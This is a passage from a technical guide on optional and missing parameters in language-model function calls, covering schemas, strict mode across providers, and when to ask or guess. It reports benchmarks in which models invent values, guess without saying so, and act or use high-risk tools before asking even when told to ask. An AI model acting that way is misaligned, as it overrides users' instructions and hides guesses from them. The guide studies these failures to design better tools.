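| 90 | 90 minutes | Grows to 90 minutes |

In `create_event`, leaving out the duration has the same effect as writing the default of 30 minutes. In `update_event`, leaving it out keeps the old value, while writing null or the default replaces it. If the user only asks to move the lunch to Friday, writing null for every other field will delete the restaurant and the guest list, and writing the defaults will cut the lunch to half an hour.

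If a call to `create_event` leaves out `visibility`, the calendar's own setting applies. Neither "private" nor "public" does this, and the function doesn't accept null, so the model can only use the calendar's setting by omitting the parameter.

The model has no access to the function's code, so it depends on the descriptions to tell these states apart. For `update_event`, two short sentences would be enough: "Parameters you leave out keep their current values. Setting a parameter to null clears it."

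### Two opposite errors

If a user types "Put an hour's lunch with Priya at Rosa's on Thursday at 12:30," the model might add an unwarranted argument, a value with no basis in the request, the context or the schema. If it makes up the address "priya@example.com" and puts it in `attendees`, the calendar immediately emails an invitation to that address. Setting `visibility` to "public" would be just as unwarranted, though the user might take longer to notice.

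The opposite mistake is to leave out a value that the request implied. A call with only a title and a start time would lose both the one-hour duration and the restaurant. The model may also put these details in the wrong field, as in the title "Lunch with Priya at Rosa's (1 hour)". The user can read that, but the calendar still blocks only thirty minutes, so a colleague can book a meeting for one o'clock.

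These calls all match the schema, so neither a validator nor strict mode will stop them. General instructions tend to reduce one error while increasing the other. Telling the model to fill in as much as it can encourages it to make up values, but if it's told to use only what the user states, it won't set a one-hour duration for a lunch even when all the user's past lunches lasted an hour.

### When a value is worth setting

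A better rule takes into account how likely the value is to be right and what depends on it. Let $p$ be the probability that a value is right, $G$ the gain if it is, and $L$ the loss if it isn't, both compared with leaving the parameter out. Setting the parameter has an expected gain of

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Here are some invented figures for "Put lunch with Priya on Thursday", with gains and losses in minutes of the user's time:

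| Argument | $p$ | $G$ | $L$ | Threshold | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `duration_minutes`: 60 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | +2.2 | Set |
| `location`: the usual café | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.5 | Leave out |
| `attendees`: Priya's address | 0.6 | 2 | 18 | 0.90 | −6.0 | Leave out |
| `visibility`: "private" | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.2 | Leave out |

An hour is a good guess for a lunch, and a wrong length is easy to fix. An invitation goes out at once and can embarrass the user, so the model needs much stronger evidence to send one. For `attendees`, $p$ is the chance both that the user wants to send an invitation and that the address belongs to the right Priya. If the user had typed "invite Priya", $p$ might rise to 0.97, and the model should set the parameter.

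In the last row, the calendar is already private by default. Writing "private" gains nothing even if it is right, so it isn't justified no matter how likely it is to be right.

The threshold also depends on how the developer designs the function. If `create_event` saved invitations as drafts, a wrong address might waste one minute of the user's time instead of eighteen. The threshold would fall to 0.33, and the model could fill in the address without being asked.

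A model doesn't normally work through this formula, and the developer can't see $p$ without something like Yu and colleagues' probe. The rule is more useful when the developer writes the definitions, because `G` and `L` are mostly properties of the parameter. The developer can estimate them in advance and tell the model how much evidence each parameter requires. The rule also leaves out a third option, asking the user.

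### Models that fill in every field

Some models fill in optional parameters even when they have no evidence for the values. Li and colleagues discovered this by accident while studying commercial services. The people-search service they tested has twenty parameters, and when they showed the models all twenty, some calls failed because the models had filled in fields they had no information about. One was a pagination cursor, a code that a service issues to mark a place in a long list of results. Another was a parameter that the service rejects whatever its value.

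Across 751 calls, two models always filled in a field whose value was unknowable (58 of 58 calls and 67 of 67), while five others never did (0 of 72). One model put "*" in every parameter available to it, although the documentation mentions no such wildcard. The tasks needed three parameters, but the average call had 5.4 and the longest had 17.

The researchers then exposed only the three relevant parameters, and the average number filled in fell to exactly 3.0. Three was the maximum, so the models left out none of the values the task needed. This is limited evidence that the opposite error, omitting a needed value, is rare when the request states the value and the schema has an obvious place for it. Values that the user only implies are harder, and these tasks didn't test them.

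Each extra field can make the call fail. If every unneeded filter independently has a 5% chance of making a search fail, a call with 17 parameters, 14 of them unneeded, would fail about half the time, since $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$. Many of these failures would probably raise no error.

Li and colleagues collected this result from one service, and only to fix a problem with their main experiment, but the difference between models is too large to be chance. A developer who changes models should count the parameters per call before and after, which requires only the logs.

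### What training data teaches

Training may explain why the models differ so much, though Li and colleagues didn't look into the cause. Developers often train models on function calls that another model generated, and the method used to generate those calls determines how often they include optional parameters.

*GOAT* (2025) describes a training framework in which a model uses an API's documentation to complete partly filled calls. The prompt requires a value for every required parameter and allows optional ones to stay empty only "if no suitable value can be determined". A language model can nearly always come up with a suitable duration or location, so the prompt probably produces calls with more optional values than users would ask for.

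In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) generate the call before the request. Their software picks a function and chooses values for its arguments, then a model writes a matching user message, such as a request for the price of Apple stock on a given date. A filter removes messages that don't fit the call. The researchers found that calls and messages agree better when generated in this order, so most arguments should have some basis in the message.

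A drawback of this order is that the model writing the message is given every value to convey and may state some that a real user would leave implicit. And if the software filled in every optional parameter first, the trained model would never see a request that omits one. Greenstein and colleagues do create incomplete requests, but they withhold required values, so the correct response is to make no call, whereas a model should still make the call when only an optional value is missing.

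A later check can remove some bad examples. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) prompts a model to check for faults, including "hallucinated" and placeholder arguments. That covers the made-up address for Priya. A missing restaurant could be caught only by the more general test of whether the calls reflect what the user wanted.

Rewards could have a similar effect. Newer Claude models sometimes add parameters that are not in the schema, and Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, suspects that they learned to do this because the software used in training accepted extra fields. If so, training with software that accepts needless optional values would not teach a model to leave them out either.

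### Optional parameters in strict mode

Strict mode can influence whether the model gives a value at all, because providers represent optional parameters in different ways.

Anthropic lets the model leave optional parameters out. The model writes the required parameters first and then any optional ones, in the order of the schema. In a call for a lunch, for example, the model can close the call after writing the start time or continue with one of the four optional parameters.

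In OpenAI's version, every parameter is required and optional ones accept null, so the model has to write every parameter's name in every call and choose between null and a value. This may reduce omissions, because the model can't skip `location` when the user has named a restaurant. But it also gives the model a chance to make up a location when the user hasn't. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model.

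An enum can prevent the model from returning null for a parameter the user left out. In *Can't emulate optional properties with Structured Outputs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked for the temperature in Portland. The prompt told a 2024 version of GPT-4o to return null for the unit if the user didn't give one, but the model always chose a unit. When the developer switched strict mode off, the model returned null.

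The schema gave the unit's type as string or null, but its enum contained only "F" and "C", so constrained decoding blocked null. Suppose null is the right answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.90, with 0.06 for "C" and 0.04 for "F". After strict mode masks null, "C" has a probability of 0.6 and "F" has 0.4, so the call contains a guessed unit.

Another developer solved the problem by adding null to the enum and changing the description to "Never set unless user-specified." The enum change was essential because the model cannot output a token that the mask has removed, whatever the description says.

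The first developer had adapted the schema from OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's current function-calling guide still has an example with this flaw, in which the unit may be a string or null but the enum lists only "celsius" and "fahrenheit". Developers who copy it should add null to the enum and test a request that doesn't mention a unit.

OpenAI's Responses API converts schemas to strict ones by default, and presumably makes optional parameters nullable when it does. A function may then receive nulls even though its original schema didn't list null as an allowed type, so its code should handle them.

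Strict mode also restricts how many optional parameters a developer can offer. According to Anthropic, each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, the set of situations the grammar has to distinguish. Four optional parameters can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and 24 in almost 17 million, although a grammar doesn't have to list every combination separately. Compiling parameters with union types, which include all nullable ones, takes an especially large amount of computation.

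Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, has its own limits, which AWS details in *Get validated JSON results from models*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can `required` leave a parameter out? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most optional parameters | None | 24 per request | 12 per schema |
| Most parameters with union types | No limit given in the function-calling guide | 16 per request | 16 per schema |

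Anthropic adds up the parameters of all strict functions in a request, so a function that works alone can fail when the developer adds others. Parameters of functions without strict mode don't count. A request within these limits can still fail, because Anthropic has further internal limits on the size of the grammar.

Bedrock returns an error immediately if a schema has too many union types. It detects too many optional parameters only while compiling the grammar, so that error can take about 90 seconds. A developer with a shorter timeout may see a lost connection instead of the message that the schema is too complex.

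A parameter with a default still counts toward Bedrock's limit on optional parameters unless it appears under `required`. AWS accepts the `default` keyword, but only as a hint to the model, and constrained decoding never inserts the value.

### Moving a schema between providers

These differences make it hard to use one schema everywhere. To work with OpenAI's strict mode, `create_event` needs the following changes (without the descriptions):

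```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "title": { "type": "string" },
    "start": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
    "duration_minutes": { "type": ["integer", "null"] },
    "attendees": {
      "type": ["array", "null"],
      "items": { "type": "string", "format": "email" }
    },
    "location": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "visibility": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
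      "enum": ["private", "public", null]
    }
  },
  "required": ["title", "start", "duration_minutes",
               "attendees", "location", "visibility"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The application can delete the nulls before it runs the function, so the parameter is absent and the code uses the default of 30 minutes as before.

Anthropic's strict mode also accepts this version but counts it toward a different limit. The original has four optional parameters, so six functions like it would reach the limit of 24. The new version has four nullable parameters, so four functions like it would reach the limit of 16. With a larger function, the choice between the two forms can determine whether the request works. If all twenty parameters of the people-search service were optional, the original form would fit Anthropic's limit but exceed Bedrock's, and the nullable form would exceed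 both providers' limits. On Bedrock, the developer could stay within both limits by leaving twelve parameters optional and making the other eight nullable.

`update_event` has a more serious problem. Its code needs absence to mean "leave this as it is" and null to mean "clear this", but OpenAI's strict mode allows only null. If the application deletes the nulls, the user can never remove a location. If it keeps them, moving the lunch to Friday erases everything the user didn't mention. The developer has to add another way to clear a field:

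```json
"clear": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {
    "type": "string",
    "enum": ["location", "attendees"]
  },
  "description": "Fields to empty because the user asked to remove them. Use [] if there are none."
}
```

Null can now mean "leave this as it is" for the other parameters. This is also safer with providers that let the model omit parameters, because the model has to name a field to erase it.

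### Descriptions and examples

The cheapest way to improve a model's choices is to explain them in the parameter's description. Anthropic recommends describing what each parameter means and how it affects the function. For an optional parameter, that should include when to set it and what happens otherwise:

```json
"duration_minutes": {
  "type": "integer",
  "default": 30,
  "description": "Length in minutes. Set this if the user gives a length or an end time, or if similar past events show a usual length. If left out, the event lasts 30 minutes."
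},
"attendees": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": { "type": "string", "format": "email" },
  "description": "People to email an invitation to, at once. Set this only if the user asks to invite someone and the address is in the contacts. Naming a person is not a request to invite them."
}
```

The two descriptions require different amounts of evidence before the model sets a value, in line with the thresholds in the lunch example. The forum's wording, "Never set unless user-specified", would suit `attendees` but would be too strict for `duration_minutes`, because the model couldn't fill in the usual length of the user's lunches.

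Examples can show a model when to include an optional parameter. When Anthropic introduced input examples in November 2025, it explained that a JSON schema can't express when to include optional parameters or which combinations of them make sense.

*Advanced tool use*, a summary of that announcement, has three examples for a function that creates support tickets. The ticket for a failing login page includes a priority, labels, the reporter's contact details, a due date and escalation instructions. The ticket for a dark mode request includes only labels and a reporter, and the ticket for a documentation change includes only a title. The model can infer from these examples that urgent problems need more detail than routine ones.

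The rise from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests covers complex parameters of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of optional parameters improved. The tests also predate the current models.

For `create_event`, the developer could add these:

```json
"input_examples": [
  {
    "title": "Dentist",
    "start": "2026-03-02T09:00:00+00:00"
  },
  {
    "title": "Lunch with Tom",
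    "start": "2026-03-03T12:30:00+00:00",
    "duration_minutes": 60
  },
  {
    "title": "Budget review",
    "start": "2026-03-04T14:00:00+00:00",
    "duration_minutes": 90,
    "attendees": ["sam@example.com"],
    "location": "Room 4"
  }
]
```

At least one example should leave out all the optional parameters. If every example includes them all, the model may include them all in every call. Anthropic's weather function has two examples that give a unit and one that doesn't.

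The examples contain only inputs, not the user messages that led to them. The model can see that the lunch with Tom lasts an hour, but it can't tell whether the user asked for an hour or the assistant inferred it. Developers therefore have to explain in the description when to set the duration. They should also choose example addresses and places that would do no harm if the model copied them into a real call.

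Anthropic estimates that a simple example adds about 20 to 50 tokens and a complex one about 100 to 200. OpenAI also recommends including examples, especially to correct repeated failures, but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse. In OpenAI's strict mode, an example should show null for an unused parameter, since the model can't leave it out.

### Removing parameters and splitting functions

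A model can't fill in a parameter that isn't exposed to it. Li and colleagues advise exposing fewer parameters, and their experiment shows the effect. A pagination cursor is easy to remove because the application can store it and add it to the next search. In a similar example from OpenAI, a refund function has no parameters because the application already has a record of which order the user selected.

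Removing a parameter also limits what the model can do. If `create_event` had no `visibility` parameter, most users wouldn't notice, because the calendar's own setting would apply. But if a user asked for a private event in a public calendar, the model couldn't create one and might create a public event instead. A parameter probably does more harm than good if, in the logs, users almost never ask for the setting but the model often fills it in.

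Splitting a function can keep an optional action available while making it a separate decision. For example, the developer could remove `attendees` from `create_event` and add a second function, `invite_to_event`, that requires an event's identifier and a list of addresses. The model then can't send invitations merely by filling in an event's fields, and the application can ask the user to confirm invitations without asking about every new event.

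The split has its own drawbacks. For events with guests, the model must make an extra call and copy the right identifier into it, and it may fail to send the invitation. Splitting also goes against Anthropic's advice to group related operations. It therefore makes most sense for parameters whose effects the user can't undo, and would be excessive for `location`.

### Writing out the default

When the default is right, the model can write it out or omit the parameter. If a parameter always has a reasonable default, Anthropic suggests making it required and having the model supply that value, because this keeps the grammar small. Including `"duration_minutes": 30` in the call also lets a confirmation screen display the length before the event is created. The result stays the same if a programmer changes the default in the code but forgets to update the schema. And because the model has to write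 a duration, it is less likely to overlook one the user mentioned.

The same requirement can produce unwarranted values. A model that must write a duration for every event may choose 45 minutes for a dentist's appointment for no particular reason. The application can't tell such a guess from a length the user specified, or a deliberate 30 from the default. If the developer later wants a longer default, they can't tell from past events which users chose 30 minutes and which never thought about the length. Written defaults also cause trouble in evaluation. For example, the judge that Alkhouli and colleagues used would count an unmentioned default as invented.

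Leaving an optional parameter out is clearly better when its default depends on something the model can't see, such as the calendar's visibility setting, or when the function changes an existing record. Passing the default explicitly works well when it is a fixed value and a wrong one does little harm. `duration_minutes` meets both conditions for new events.

A developer can also get many of the advantages of both by giving the model an explicit way to choose nothing. An empty list can mean that nobody gets an invitation, and an extra value in an enum can stand for the calendar's own setting:

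```json
"duration_minutes": {
  "type": "integer",
  "description": "Length in minutes. Use 30 unless the user or similar past events indicate another length."
},
"attendees": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": { "type": "string", "format": "email" },
  "description": "People to email an invitation to, at once. Use [] unless the user asks to invite someone."
},
"location": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
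  "description": "Where the event takes place. Use null if the user has not indicated a place."
},
"visibility": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["calendar_default", "private", "public"],
  "description": "Use calendar_default unless the user asks for something else."
}
```

This version lists all six parameters under `required` and has only one union type, so it fits the rules of all three providers. The application must convert `calendar_default` into an absent parameter before it runs the function. A model that tends to fill in every field can do so without inventing anything, because the description specifies a harmless value for each field.

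## When required information is missing

A model that knows nothing about an optional parameter can leave it out. It can't leave out `start`, because a call without a start time fails. Suppose the user who types "Put lunch with Priya on Thursday" installed the assistant this morning. The calendar holds no earlier lunches, and nothing else in the context points to a time. The model can then do one of four things:

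- ask the user, "What time on Thursday?"
- look the time up with another function, for instance by searching the user's email for a message from Priya
- guess 12:30, create the event, and tell the user that the time was a guess
- decline, and say what is missing

The model should first look up the missing information if it can, because a lookup takes none of the user's time. Declining makes most sense when nobody is there to answer a question, as in an overnight job that turns emails into events. Otherwise, the choice is usually between asking the user and guessing openly. Models often guess without saying so, which is worse than any of the four options.

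### Why models invent a time

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, reports that models tend to make up plausible values for missing required parameters instead of asking for them. The usual explanation is that models learn by predicting the next token. This is plausible, since in the code and logs they learn from, a date nearly always follows `"start":`, and calls rarely break off so that someone can ask a question. But nearly all language models learn this way, and they differ greatly in how often they ask, so later training must matter too.

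The schema also makes the model more likely to invent a value. Listing `start` under `required` indicates that it needs a value, and the date format leaves no way to write "not known". Strict mode can't prevent an invented time because it enforces only the schema. The model can still ask for the time instead of calling the function, unless the developer forces a call.

### When a question is worth asking

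Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong call, and $c$ the cost of a question. Guessing costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Asking costs $c$, provided that the answer settles the matter. The model should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)L > c$$

which is the same as saying that $p$ is below $1 - c/L$.

Suppose that 12:30 has a 60% chance of being right and that a question takes half a minute of the user's time. The other figures in this table are also invented, and the user's time lost is given in minutes.

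| Call | Cost if wrong | Average cost of guessing | Guess only if $p$ is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private entry, and the model mentions the guess | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | Guess |
| Private entry, and the model says nothing | 5 | 2.0 | 0.90 | Ask |
| Invitation to Priya | 18 | 7.2 | 0.97 | Ask |

In the first row, the user reads that 12:30 was a guess and corrects it at once. If the model says nothing, the user may plan the rest of Thursday around the wrong time. Mentioning the guess hardly helps with the invitation, because Priya has already received it. Even a model that was 95% sure of the time should ask before inviting her, since guessing would still lose 0.9 minutes on average.

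For many small private actions, correcting a wrong guess takes no longer than answering a question. In these cases $L$ is no greater than $c$, so asking is never better than guessing, however uncertain the model is.

The rule is a special case of a more general one that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take from decision theory. Let $b$ be the model's belief, which gives a probability to each thing the user might want, and let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action under that belief. If the answer to question $q$ is $y$, the belief changes to $b_y$. The question is worth

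$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the model should ask if this exceeds $c$. In the lunch example, a right call is worth 0 and a wrong one $-L$, so $V(b) = -(1-p)L$. A complete answer raises this to 0, which makes the question worth $(1-p)L$. If the answer is less helpful and leaves the call with only a probability $r$ of being right, the question is worth $(r-p)L$. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) draws out the extreme case: a question has no informational value if its answer would change neither the model's belief nor the merits of the available actions.

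Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these probabilities themselves and simulate the user's possible answers. Across guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One game combined two tasks, guessing animals for 1 point and diagnosing diseases for 10. When the penalty for asking was small, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best rule of the form "ask until you are 90% sure". A fixed threshold should do badly here because it applies the same standard of certainty to both tasks.

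### Do models notice the gap?

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called Fail-TaLMs. They collected 906 working tools, such as weather and railway services, and wrote 575 requests that the tools could fulfil. Then they removed necessary details by hand to make 599 incomplete requests, so that "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" In another 575 cases, they left the request alone and took away a tool. GPT-4o judged the answers. Some runs also let the model put questions to a person. These are the pass rates for three models, all from 2024:

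| Model | Complete request | Incomplete | Incomplete, may ask | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 36% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen 72B | 54% | 40% | 48% | 29% |

Asking for the missing information recovered most of the lost score for the two models that did it often. Llama 405B recovered all of it, rising from 25% to 53%, the same as its score on complete requests.

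The middle column is probably too generous. GPT-4o passed 33% of the incomplete requests while its output stated that no needed information was missing. A model asked "How is the stock performance today?" might report on the S&P 500, which is a sensible reading, but the user may have had a particular stock in mind. Such a guess does little harm when the tool only reads data.

When a tool was missing, being able to ask a person for help made almost no difference. GPT-4o stayed at 28% and Claude at 25%. This is partly to be expected, because a person can't replace some tools, such as a rocket simulator. But the models also did no better on tasks where a person could easily have helped, such as telling a joke, and they asked for help in fewer than one in five of those cases.

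Guessing is riskier when the call changes something. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven newer models on 45 ambiguous office tasks, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread holds two messages with that subject. The system prompt told the models to ask instead of guessing, but they acted before asking in 38.8% of runs, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 10.6% when the possible targets were unconnected and 76.1% when they belonged to the same thread, series or group of tickets, though the second figure comes from only eight tasks.

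### Short requests on a phone

Incomplete requests are common. For *HammerBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined anonymised logs from a mobile assistant and found that 76% of queries had fewer than ten tokens. They used language models to write requests of similar length for 1,063 functions modelled on popular apps, and checked them partly by hand. The benchmark has 3,240 single requests that lack some required values.

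The model under test drafts a call from the information it has so far. The draft counts as correct if the function and all the parameter names are right, so a model loses the point if it fills in a parameter too early.

| Model | Complete requests | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 58.1% |
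| Ministral-8B | 78.0% | 32.2% |

Testing only complete requests can hide large differences between models. Five models scored within about five points of each other on complete requests but were up to 47 points apart on incomplete ones. In conversations where the assistant collects the values one at a time, Ministral wrote wrong parameter names in 52.5% of its first drafts of the function call and 18.1% of its last drafts, when it had all the values it needed. GPT-4o did so in 8.5% of its first drafts and 6.6% of its last.

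Partial answers cause similar trouble. When the assistant asked several questions at once and the user answered only one, most of the smaller models completed a smaller share of turns before their first error than when the user answered them all. That share fell from 46.4% to 25.9% for ToolACE-8B and from 73.2% to 68.5% for GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model to handle missing information. One version of Qwen2.5-7B learned to ask questions until it had every value, then make the call. The other learned to draft a call at every turn, while ordinary code checked the draft against the schema to find what was still missing. On 100 new conversations, the first version succeeded in 68% and the second in 84%. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few conversations, but leaving the check to code makes sense because a program can easily find an empty required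 field.

### Faulty requests and several rounds of questions

Users also give wrong or confusing information, and may not answer questions clearly. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with tasks that at least two of three models could complete, then introduced one of four faults: an obscured goal, a false premise, a missing or muddled parameter, or ambiguous wording. A language model played the user, who could be precise, vague, dependent, evasive or hurried.

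In operating-system and database tasks, parameter faults lowered scores the most. Qwen3's score fell from 91.8% to 45.2%, then recovered about half the loss, reaching 67.8%, when the model was allowed to ask questions. Across the seven models, asking questions raised scores by an average of 20 points for parameter faults but only about 8 for false premises. Questions work well for missing values because the model can name exactly what it needs.

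However, the models often acted too soon. When there were parameter faults or false premises, they used a high-risk tool before asking in more than 70% of the cases that involved such a tool.

On web API tasks, letting models ask questions made results worse, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found that some models stopped writing valid JSON once they had switched to conversation. Others mistook technical API errors for signs of an unclear request and gave up. Strict mode should prevent the first problem, and clearer error messages might reduce the second, so these results are better evidence about the interface than about the value of asking.

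Success also depended on the kind of user, averaging 57% with evasive users, 67% with precise ones and 70% with hurried ones. In the rule, an evasive user lowers $r$, so the same question is worth less.

### Choosing which question to ask

If several things are missing, the model has to choose between questions. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) ranked questions about incomplete posts by how useful their answers were likely to be. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the idea to function calls. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works like this:

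1. A language model drafts several possible calls and marks each parameter it can't fill as unknown.
2. The software scores each draft's certainty by multiplying one number per parameter. A specified value counts as 1. An unknown one counts as $1/n$ if $n$ values are still possible, or as 0.0001 if the possibilities are unlimited.
3. If the best draft is certain enough, the software runs it.
4. Otherwise, the language model proposes questions, each about particular parameters, and the software scores them.
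5. The system asks the best question, uses the answer to rule out values, and recalculates. It runs the best draft if no question scores at least a tenth of that draft's certainty, or if it has used up its allowance of questions.

The score of a question is

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_m \max_{d \in D_m} \pi(d) - \max_d \pi(d) - \lambda \sum_a n_a$$

Here $\pi(d)$ is the certainty of draft $d$, and $D_m$ is the group of drafts that would remain after the $m$-th possible answer. The first two terms give the expected gain in the chance of making the right call. The last term penalizes repetition, where $n_a$ is the number of earlier questions about parameter $a$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

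Suppose the user wants to invite Priya, the contacts include two Priyas, and the calendar is free at 12:00, 12:30 and 13:00. That makes six possible calls, each with a certainty of 1/6. Asking for the time scores $3/6 - 1/6 \approx 0.33$, and asking which Priya scores $2/6 - 1/6 \approx 0.17$, so the system asks for the time. If the user says 12:30, two possible calls remain, each with a certainty of 1/2. Asking which Priya now scores 0.5, and asking for the time again scores −0.5.

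Suri and colleagues tested the system on requests from which they had hidden up to three arguments, or which already lacked some, with a language model playing the user. The 213 ambiguous tasks cover documents, cars, shares, travel and files. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous tasks | Questions, ambiguous tasks | Questions, nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that may ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
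| Questions chosen by entropy of sampled solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| Agent prompted with schema details | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent's four-point lead over the agent prompted with schema details could be chance, given how much scores varied between tasks, but the drop in the number of questions is too large to be chance. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete.

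The formula ignores how much harm a wrong call would do, so it treats a private entry and an invitation alike. It assumes that all possible values are equally likely, although people eat lunch at 12:30 more often than at 11:00. It also has no penalty for length, so "What time, and which Priya?" would score 0.83 and beat both shorter questions, although HammerBench suggests that some models cope badly if the user answers only half of such a question. Finally, the formula depends on step 1. If the language model writes an invented time into the draft instead of marking it unknown, the software may treat that time as certain.

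### Questions that don't help

The formulas assume that the model asks about the right thing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how often this happens in 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that the model can't fill by itself. A simulated colleague supplies the missing fact if the question targets a gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". On the database tasks, the models had three tries each:

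| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-5.4 asked too few questions. Gemini found far more of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were useless. Some of these may have been reasonable but not recognised by the simulated colleague.

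Asking more questions can even make results slightly worse. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small model to an agent that handles retail and airline requests. The model could question the user after each tool call. Before training, it intervened 4.2 times per task, and the success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. The researchers then trained it with rewards based on how much each answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. After this training, it intervened 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%. When the rewards instead went to questions that another language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%. These differences are small for a test of 165 tasks, but they are consistent with the view that a well-phrased question isn't necessarily useful.

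Missing information can also arrive too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from longer tasks and supplied it after a fixed share of the work. In one set of tasks, where the missing information was a data source or similar input, models solved 57% when they had it from the start, 46% when they received it a tenth of the way through, 36% at halfway and 25% near the end. That last figure is worse than the 33% they solved when they never received it. Information about the goal lost most of its value sooner. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough. For a single calendar call, the only sensible time to ask is before the call. An assistant arranging a whole trip could ask later, but it should settle the dates before it starts to book.

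Most of these tests simulate the user. They can count questions, but they can't show how soon a real person tires of them.

### What providers say about their own models

In mid-2026, when Opus 4.8 was its latest Opus model, Anthropic recommended Opus for complex tools and ambiguous requests because it "seeks clarification when needed". It recommended the smaller Haiku models for straightforward tools but warned that they "may infer missing parameters". Anthropic gave no figures for either claim. OpenAI warns about made-up values in structured outputs generally and doesn't distinguish between models.

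A model that asks "when needed" may still guess often. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the earlier Opus 4.6 acted without asking on 31.1% of the ambiguous tasks. How often models ask also varies widely between providers. When Gulati and colleagues let models ask freely in 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A developer who switches to a cheaper model should therefore test it on requests with a required value removed, since complete requests won't show whether it asks less often.

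### Lookups, gaps and confirmations

A lookup function can find a missing value. For the calendar, useful lookups would search past events, free times and contacts. They should return every match, because if a contact search returns only the most likely Priya, the model can't see that it needs to ask which one the user meant. Lookups also help models notice what is missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, without access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

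The developer can also give the model an honest way to fill a required field:

```json
"start": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "format": "date-time",
  "description": "Start, with UTC offset. Use null if neither the user nor the calendar indicates a time. The application will then ask the user."
}
```

The application checks for a null time before it creates anything and, if it finds one, asks the user for the time. This works in strict mode and with a forced call. It is close to the drafting method that did well in HammerBench, though the model still has to fill in null rather than a plausible time.

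When a call reaches other people or can't be undone, the application should hold it until the user confirms. Instructing the model in the prompt to ask first isn't enough, because models given that instruction often went ahead anyway. The confirmation should show the values the model chose and everyone the call will affect. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the user asks only to move a review to 11:00, but the event includes people from outside the company, and the task tests whether the model mistakenly sends them new invitations. If the confirmation listed those people, the user could stop the emails before they went out.

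Confirming every call would waste time. Suppose a confirmation click takes 0.1 minutes and the model is 99% sure of the start time. A wrong private entry that nobody mentions wastes 5 minutes, and a wrong invitation wastes 18. With a 1% chance of error, the average losses are 0.05 and 0.18 minutes, so the click is worth it only for the invitation.

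## Acting on what the user did not say

Implicit intent is a goal, constraint or value that the user did not state but that the context supports. A model can sometimes use it to fill in a missing value without asking the user. For example, if the user has just asked when Priya is free and then types "Great, put lunch in then," the time is already in the conversation.

*UserBench* (2025) gives three reasons why requests leave so much out. Users often begin before they have decided what they want, they reveal it gradually, and they sometimes soften or hide it for social reasons. *Tell Me More!* (2024) introduced IN3, an early benchmark of vague tasks annotated with the missing details. It also presented a model trained to ask about those details and suggest likely answers. Newer benchmarks also test whether a model can find the missing details without asking.

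### Where the evidence lies

The evidence for implicit intent can be in four places:

| Evidence | What the user types | What the call should contain |
|---|---|---|
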